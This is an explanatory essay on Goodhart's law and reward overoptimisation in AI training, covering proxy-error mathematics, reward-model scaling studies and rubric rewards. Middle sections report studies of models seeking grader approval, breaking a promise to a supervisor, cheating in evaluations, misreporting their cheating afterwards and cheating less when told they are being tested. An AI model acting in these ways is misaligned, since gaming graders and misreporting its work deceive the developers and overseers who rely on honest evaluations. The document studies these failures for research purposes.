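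The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think arguably came before Goodhart's. According to Campbell, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His law therefore covers damage to the process as well as to the indicator, while Goodhart's sentence covers only the indicator. In 1976 Campbell applied his law to schools, writing that achievement tests can be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching too.

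The wording of Goodhart's law that most people quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who took the idea from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart wrote only that a relationship between quantities tends to collapse. The popular version applies to every measure without exception. Taken literally, it is false, because Go programs trained to win do get better at Go.

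The popular version also leaves open whether targeting a measure harms the goal. One of Strathern's examples was the upper second-class degree. The more people expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. That would be true even if every student had learned more than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Garrabrant had proposed in 2017 that this happens through at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. His running example was a basketball scout who wants good players and judges them by their height.

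### Regressional Goodhart

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. A simple model is R = V + random noise, where R is the score and V is the true value. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player because many other things matter too.

Suppose ten essays all deserve 70 points, and the judge's marks are off by up to 5 points either way. The top essay might get 74, and all four extra points would be luck. In a real class the essays differ in quality, so the top essay is probably good as well as lucky, but on average it deserves less than its mark.

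If this is the only problem, Garrabrant advises picking the option with the highest score anyway, since no other option can be expected to do better. A designer can also look for a more accurate proxy. To estimate how good the winner is, they can score it again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's. With a rubric, one judge could choose the answer and a different one could estimate its quality. Running the same judge twice would help less, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

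Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of inexact measure avoids this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four variants to beat. Both can be right, because a designer who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the estimate to match but still can't tell which high scorers were lucky.

### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases very different from those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. For example, what a basketball scout had learned from ordinary tall players wouldn't apply to Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

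This can happen when the designer's rule is too simple and fits only the range they have seen. Suppose the true value of r references in an essay is 4r − 0.1r² points. A teacher who has only seen essays with up to five references would find a nearly straight line, at roughly 3.5 points per reference. The true value peaks at 20 references and falls back to zero at 40, where the straight line would give 140 points.

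In other cases the rule is correct within a certain range, but a different rule applies beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a judge model might mark essays accurately up to a certain length but miss errors in longer ones.

Garrabrant also describes a case where the proxy and the goal are positively correlated, but the highest values of the proxy rule out high values of the goal. Suppose a word limit keeps R² + V² from exceeding 100. An essay that scores 8 can then have a quality of up to 6, but one with the maximum score of 10 must have a quality of 0. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of a few essays gets more of both. Someone who picks from an enormous number gets a score near 10 and a quality near zero.

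His remedy is to aim for a high proxy value but not an extreme one. One method is quantilisation, choosing at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Another is regularisation, which can mean penalising a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. Stopping training early has a similar purpose for a model trained with a rubric.

*Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. A judge that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may therefore misjudge the answers that training eventually produces.

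### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy, and the action itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a basketball team can make its players taller by putting them in high heels, but they won't play any better.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene, and essays can illustrate all of them.

- **A shared cause.** Hours of reading improve an essay and also lengthen its reference list. If a college makes every student read for exactly ten hours, the essays may get better. But reading time no longer varies, so the length of the list becomes a poor guide to which essay is best.
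- **A step between the goal and the proxy.** A student who understands medicine uses the right technical terms, and those terms raise the mark. A tutor who drills the terms can raise the mark without improving the student's understanding.
- **The proxy itself.** A teacher can simply change the grades. Copying references from somebody else's list has much the same effect.

According to Garrabrant, causal Goodhart disappears if people only select cases with a high proxy value and do nothing to produce them. Two examples are choosing essays by their number of references, if they were written before anyone knew about the count, and best-of-n sampling, which chooses among answers the model would have written anyway.

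Training a model on a rubric is closer to an intervention than using the rubric to choose between answers, because training changes how the model writes. The model can learn to produce the sentence that meets a criterion without the reasoning that used to lead to that sentence. A rubric that works well for choosing between answers can therefore fail as a training reward.

When selection isn't enough, Garrabrant suggests working out the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to increase the proxy. For a checklist, that means asking whether adding an item would improve a mediocre answer. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction usually would, but an extra citation often wouldn't.

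### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, players who know that the scout wants height can lie about theirs. Garrabrant regards this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and in the central bank example, banks and their customers are the agents who make the figure unreliable.

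Manheim and Garrabrant model one version with two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

A regulator chooses cases by the metric M_R, which is its goal G_R plus an irrelevant quantity, X. An agent with its own goal, G_A, sees this and favours cases in which both X and G_A are high. When the regulator then picks the cases with the highest scores, it tends to pick ones with a high X, and so also serves the agent's goal.

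Suppose a teacher's marks reflect both an essay's quality and the length of its reference list, and a student wants free evenings. The student adds the most references to the essays they spent the least time on. Some of the highest-marked essays will then be those the student worked on least.

In another version, the regulator gives the agent an incentive to raise a metric, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator hadn't considered. This version is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

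Garrabrant offers few remedies. Keeping the proxy secret may work against ordinary people, such as employees who don't know how their manager evaluates them, but he doubts it would work against a far more intelligent adversary. He also suggests using a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything, though he says this isn't a good plan.

Secrecy has another weakness with rubrics, because even if a developer hides the criteria from the policy, training gradually reveals them by giving higher rewards to answers that meet them.

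### Which variants fit the boat

The CoastRunners boat is mainly a case of extremal and causal Goodhart. It fits the extremal variant because circling in the lagoon was very different from the ordinary racing that made the score seem a good proxy, though the score itself was not very extreme. It fits the causal variant because the agent raised its score by hitting the targets without driving the course, which did not advance the goal.

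Regressional Goodhart doesn't explain much about the CoastRunners result. The agent earned its points repeatedly, so its score wasn't a lucky result of noisy measurement.

The adversarial variant fits the boat race only loosely. As in the cobra story, the designers offered a reward and the agent found a way to collect it that they had overlooked. But Manheim and Garrabrant define an agent's goal under an incentive as its original goal plus the regulator's metric, and the boat had no original goal to pursue against its designers' interests.

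### Two objections to the list

Critics have objected that regressional Goodhart is just ordinary error. A scout who picks players by height won't always get the best one. But if taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, height is as good a guide among the tallest players as among the rest, so it hasn't stopped being a good measure.

The complaint about the name is fair, but some information is still lost, because the correlation usually weakens within a group already selected for high scores. Height, for example, is less useful for comparing players over two metres tall than for comparing all the applicants.

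Ordinary error can be harmful too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimising a measure depends critically on how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, optimising the measure can lead to worse results on the goal. A judge that is usually a few points off, but occasionally gives full marks to nonsense, could be much more dangerous under strong optimisation than its average error suggests.

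The other objection is that the adversarial category is too broad. It includes a player who lies about their height, executives who inflate reported earnings to get a bonus, and an employee who follows a badly designed incentive. It is also defined by who caused the problem, while regressional and extremal Goodhart have statistical definitions.

Manheim has acknowledged that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. The 2018 paper divides it into several cases, and he has since argued that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, a student who pads a reference list is deliberately producing a causal Goodhart failure.

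The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because an agent that understands the scoring can adapt when a designer changes the rubric, whereas random error stays the same.

### Models that reason about their grader

For a long time, adversarial Goodhart was a mostly hypothetical concern for language models. When Gao and colleagues studied training against reward models in 2022, they did not expect to see it, because they thought their models weren't powerful enough to carry out such strategies.

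Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They examined whether models act on beliefs about their grader, meaning whatever scores their output, and call this behaviour reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for the grader's approval and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

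The researchers separated the two by training two copies of a model on different claims about what graders and users prefer. Each copy was trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers measured how closely each copy's code followed the style its graders supposedly preferred.

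They set the grader against another party because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style might reasonably infer that users like it too. They also tried the method on models trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but results were mixed for the model trained to please users.

The main test used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

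The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

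The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it was given the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did little to make it less honest. The large change came from its belief that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents that gave it this belief also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring task completion.

Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. In the original gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points. The gap was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained with rewards the model could get by cheating. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

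This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, but the researchers checked this and several other explanations, and none accounted for the results.

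The definition of reward-seeking covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it as a means to something else. Such a model need not have a goal opposed to its developers'. According to OpenAI's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other. A model can learn a narrow reward hack without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

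In the same study, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number. The prompt contained a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. A model that looks for such clues could also guess at a rubric's criteria and write to satisfy them instead of the person who asked. The study didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that keeping a rubric secret would be enough to prevent it.

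### How often the newest models cheat

In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models during cybersecurity tests and counted actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

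AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only five models were tested, which is too few to rule out a trend.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. All but one model cheated, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

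Some of the newest models do much better. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Some rates in the table come directly from the tracker, and the rest are tracker rates reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
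|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The clearest sign of a decline is the fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is a lighter type of model, so the comparison may not be fair.

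These rates depend heavily on the test. Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but it used an engine every time in Hoang's original chess test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10% on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs was still developing, both well above Gray Swan's 4.1%.

peralice also found that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on whether it is told about the test. In one environment it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

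peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's low rates on tests may partly reflect its ability to recognise them, and it could cheat more often in ordinary use. But the extra line may also have made it clearer that a shortcut was unwanted, much as Hoang's definition of "ability" did for Astra.

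## How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Goodhart's law is not quantitative, but a developer who trains a model against a rubric has to decide when to stop. That decision depends on how much of each rise in the score reflects real improvement and whether further training could do harm. Both depend on the kind of errors in the score.

### When errors only dilute the gain

Write the score as R = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent, each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and X averages zero. If the average of V is μ, an answer that scores r has an expected true value of

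E[V | R = r] = μ + (r − μ) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

To see why, suppose V has three times the variance of X. A normal quantity can be split into smaller independent ones, so V − μ behaves like the sum of three independent pieces, each with the same distribution as X. The score's distance from the average is then the sum of four such pieces, three real and one error. Since the pieces are interchangeable, each supplies a quarter of that distance on average, so we should expect three quarters of a high score's distance above the average to be real.

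When quality and scoring error have equal variances, on average half of the points an answer scores above the mean reflect real quality. Suppose answers average 60 points, and quality and error both have a standard deviation of 5. The true quality of an answer that scores 70 is then 65 on average, and that of an answer that scores 80 is 70.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that under it the expected value of the goal always rises with the proxy. Errors of this kind can still leave the result below what a developer expected from the score.

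Choosing from more answers brings diminishing returns, because high scores get harder to find. In the example, the best of 10 answers has an expected quality of 65.4, the best of 100 has 68.9 and the best of 1,000 has 71.5.

### Rare but very large errors

Suppose a different judge scores answers exactly right 999 times in 1,000. The other time, it adds a random bonus to the score, regardless of the answer's quality. The bonuses are so large, and vary so much in size, that the answer with the biggest bonus always wins.

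| Answers sampled | Expected quality of the winner, normal errors | Expected quality of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| 100 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| 10,000 | 73.6 | 60.0 |

The second judge is better at 10 and at 100 samples. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer gets a bonus, and the winner is then an average answer. With 10,000 this is almost certain, so choosing the winner is little better than choosing an answer at random.

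A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens when the errors in a score are heavy-tailed. They kept only the top-scoring fraction of options and calculated the correlation between score and goal within that group. In what they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to about zero, so pushing the score higher is useless, while in the strong form it turns negative, so doing so is harmful.

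Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version of Goodhart's law, because the correlation between proxy and goal fades extremely slowly. Errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, can produce the strong form. If the goal also lies between 0 and 1, its expected value first rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection.

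A poor answer needs a bigger scoring error than a good one to pass the same high cutoff. When errors follow a power law, those that pass a cutoff tend to overshoot it, and the bigger the error needed, the bigger the overshoot. So among the answers that pass, the poorer ones tend to have higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that a developer should not select a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. The limit is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-n sampling picks roughly the top 1/n of answers, so the rule would limit even a judge with a correlation of 0.99 to about the best of seven.

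This rule would exclude much ordinary practice, but it applies only to heavy-tailed errors. With normal errors, another of their approximations suggests that a correlation of 0.99 keeps the score informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. The goal's tail also matters, because a high score remains an excellent sign if extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors. In one of their examples both tails are heavy, and the harm starts only at about the top one in four million, although the rule would advise stopping at about one in 256.

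A developer therefore can't work out from a correlation how far to optimise a proxy. Two judges could agree with experts equally well on ordinary answers, and one could stay reliable under millions of times more selection than the other.

### Errors that favour bad answers

All of this assumes that the errors have nothing to do with quality. A good answer is then at least as likely as a bad one to pass any cutoff, so selecting by score can waste effort but can't lower the average quality. The average can fall only if the errors favour bad answers. This is easy to imagine with a rubric, since a model that fills its answer with phrases the judge rewards has less room for anything useful.

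Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal, even though the goal's correlation with the score fades among the top options. They call this the benign form. Their formula also implies that, for normally distributed quantities, stricter selection can lower the goal only if the score was negatively correlated with it from the start, so dependence alone doesn't explain a rise followed by a fall.

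In their second example, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for very high scores then drives the expected goal towards zero, its minimum. Making extreme errors rarer doesn't always help, and in this example a lighter tail makes the problem worse. Doubling a high cutoff cuts the expected goal to about a quarter in one version, and to about a sixteenth in a version with a lighter tail.

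El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case. The judge's errors average zero and have the same spread at every level of quality, so an ordinary check of the judge would find nothing wrong. But the most extreme errors are more common for worse options, so the quality of the chosen options falls without limit as selection gets harder.

Both are mathematical constructions, and neither shows how often real judges behave this way. But they do show that a developer needs to test whether the judge makes its largest mistakes on bad answers, because its average accuracy doesn't reveal this.

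### Staying close to the starting policy

Regularisation keeps a policy near its starting behaviour, where the score was presumably accurate. Developers usually measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if both policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge.

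Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy can fail as a precaution when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence close to zero, yet give answers no better than the starting policy's. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer whose score is inflated by an enormous error.

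Suppose the starting policy produces an error of more than t points with probability 1/t³. A new policy that gave answers with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time would raise the average score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would be about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. With errors above a million points, one such answer in 100,000 would be enough for the same gain, and the divergence would fall to about 0.0003. The KL penalty stays small because it depends much more on how often the policy changes its behaviour than on how large the errors are.

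The theorem shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how the training unfolds. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A rubric with a maximum total is a bounded reward, although padding can still raise the score.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises the expected value of the goal, without limit if the goal has no upper bound. This can fail if the errors are light-tailed but depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a score that is exact for very good and very bad options but has large, normally distributed errors for middling ones, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling options.

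Kwa and colleagues also looked at two openly available reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. A computer search found strings with higher scores, but these were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases. Still, heavy tails don't look like the usual reason chatbots get worse under training. The researchers suspect instead that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the text.

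### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the goal. They proved that if all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning policies that can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the goal is constant, or when the two rank all policies identically. In the latter case, the proxy is as good as the goal.

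The cleaning robot shows how randomness causes this. The proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, was safe when the robot either always or never cleaned each room. It stops being safe when the robot can clean a room on only some days. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and cleans one room. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine days out of ten, cleans 1.9 rooms on average but scores only 0.9.

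The same trick works generally. Suppose a proxy gives two policies the same score, but one is really better. If the better policy occasionally acts like one that scores lower, its score drops below the other's, but if it does so rarely enough, it is still the better policy. (If no policy scores lower, the worse policy can occasionally act like one that scores higher instead.) A useful proxy nearly always has ties like this, because it leaves out some of what matters.

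The result changes when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies in such a set don't all behave identically, there is a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. The robot, for example, has only eight policies if it never acts at random, one for each combination of rooms. But they proved only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer still has to find it. The strict result also still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only those that rarely act at random, because both sets contain a continuous range of policies.

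Language models choose their words partly at random, and training shifts the probabilities in small steps, so they are closer to the strict case. Training may still go well, because a training run passes through a finite series of versions and the proxy may rank all of them correctly. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that finding out when it happens takes experiments.

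### The first careful measurement

Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022. Researchers had often seen models get worse under too much optimisation, but collecting enough human judgements to measure this properly would have been expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold standard and treated its scores as the truth.

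The researchers used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

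Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the rise fades and reverses. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far. Since KL divergence is d², this point has four times the KL divergence of the peak.

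For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues use log n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence, which is an upper bound. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values). The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 150 samples. A developer who takes several times too many samples loses little, since 95% of the maximum gain remains at 1,000 samples. About two thirds remains at 60,000 samples, and none at about 24 million, where the divergence is 16.

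For reinforcement learning, the same calculation shows the gain disappearing entirely at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer than best-of-n, because it uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the two scales aren't comparable. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

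The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for doubt, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it gives an infinite slope at the starting point, so it can't be right there.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

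If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, optimisation would never lower the gold score, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The gold model is the main weakness of the study. It belongs to the same family as the proxies, so it may share faults with them that the comparison can't detect. It also can't show where human judgements differ from what people want.

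### What later work confirms and changes

Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other models and training methods, including rubric rewards. They have also made it clearer that the fall isn't inevitable. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible patterns as optimisation gets stronger, in which the true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. There may be others, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for one heavy-tailed error distribution suggest a rise, a fall and a second rise, although they aren't sure the numbers are reliable.

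Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. With little data, allowing more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation, so the divergence allowed should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

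Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score and fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M fitted about equally well. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training any policies, and they used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

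Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using judges that compare two stories and write a verdict. Their gold judge was trained on Reddit votes. In one run, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. In other runs, the gold rating was still at or near its peak when training stopped.

Some of their judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies with lower peak ratings. A judge with 79.2% accuracy, saved partway through its own training, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This fits the mathematics, since accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show how a judge will assess the stories that training produces.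 However, the two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the lower ratings.

Two of Raychev and colleagues' findings with reasoning judges differ from what Gao and colleagues found in 2022. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of policy, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier in training. The largest peaked at around step 130, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping early, but Raychev and colleagues got clearly better results with weaker regularisation. The peak gold rating was 357 with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest. Staying close to the starting policy can evidently prevent a lot of real improvement, at least by the gold judge's standard.

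That standard is open to question. A policy can evidently do well with a gold judge while developing habits that most readers would dislike. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated version began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the policies trained by the two kinds of judge, those trained by the immediate judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

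Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that developers can't know in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how far anyone optimises it. They are right that theory alone doesn't locate the turning point, because it depends on errors in answers the model hasn't written yet. But they also think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, which the experiments don't establish. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and several of the policies Raychev and colleagues trained improved almost to the end.

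The turning point can also be partly predicted from early measurements, as the test with 60,000 samples showed. Gao and colleagues could make that prediction because they had gold scores for the first 1,000. A developer training on a rubric would also need a better judge than the one supplying the reward to check some of the answers, and to keep checking as the answers change.

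## How a rubric becomes a training reward, and what it has gained

A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests. Medical advice, research plans and stories have no answer key, because many different answers can be good, and each has to be good in several ways. To train a model on such tasks, developers need a judge, and the simplest method is to ask the judge for an overall score.

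An overall mark is hard to check because it doesn't show which qualities the judge considered. It can also miss obvious faults. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a large language model mark two attempts to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. It gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist asking whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

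That is one example, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found the same tendency across a large set of medical questions. They paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Who writes the criteria

Most methods use a separate rubric for each prompt, so a developer may need thousands of them. Experts can write them, or correct a model's drafts. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. One physician suggested changes to each draft and a second checked them. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly $2 per rubric.

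A model can also write a rubric from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues had this done for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, asking for 7 to 20 criteria each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended dose for the first four hours is only about 150. An answer gets 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 4 for explaining why a partial correction is safer. The model's task is mostly to turn the reference answer into criteria, so a mistake in that answer can end up in the rubric.

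*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used published papers in much the same way. One model read a paper, described the research goal behind it and listed 15 things a good plan should include. Another model kept the best 10. Experts rated 84% of the criteria they examined as at least necessary for a good plan.

Viswanathan and colleagues had no reference answers, so they collected answers of varying quality from four small models and had a larger model write checklists of the ways an answer could fail. Training with these checklists produced a better model than training with checklists written from the instruction alone.

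### From verdicts to a score

For each criterion, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts as follows. If criterion k has weight wₖ and verdict gₖ, the reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|

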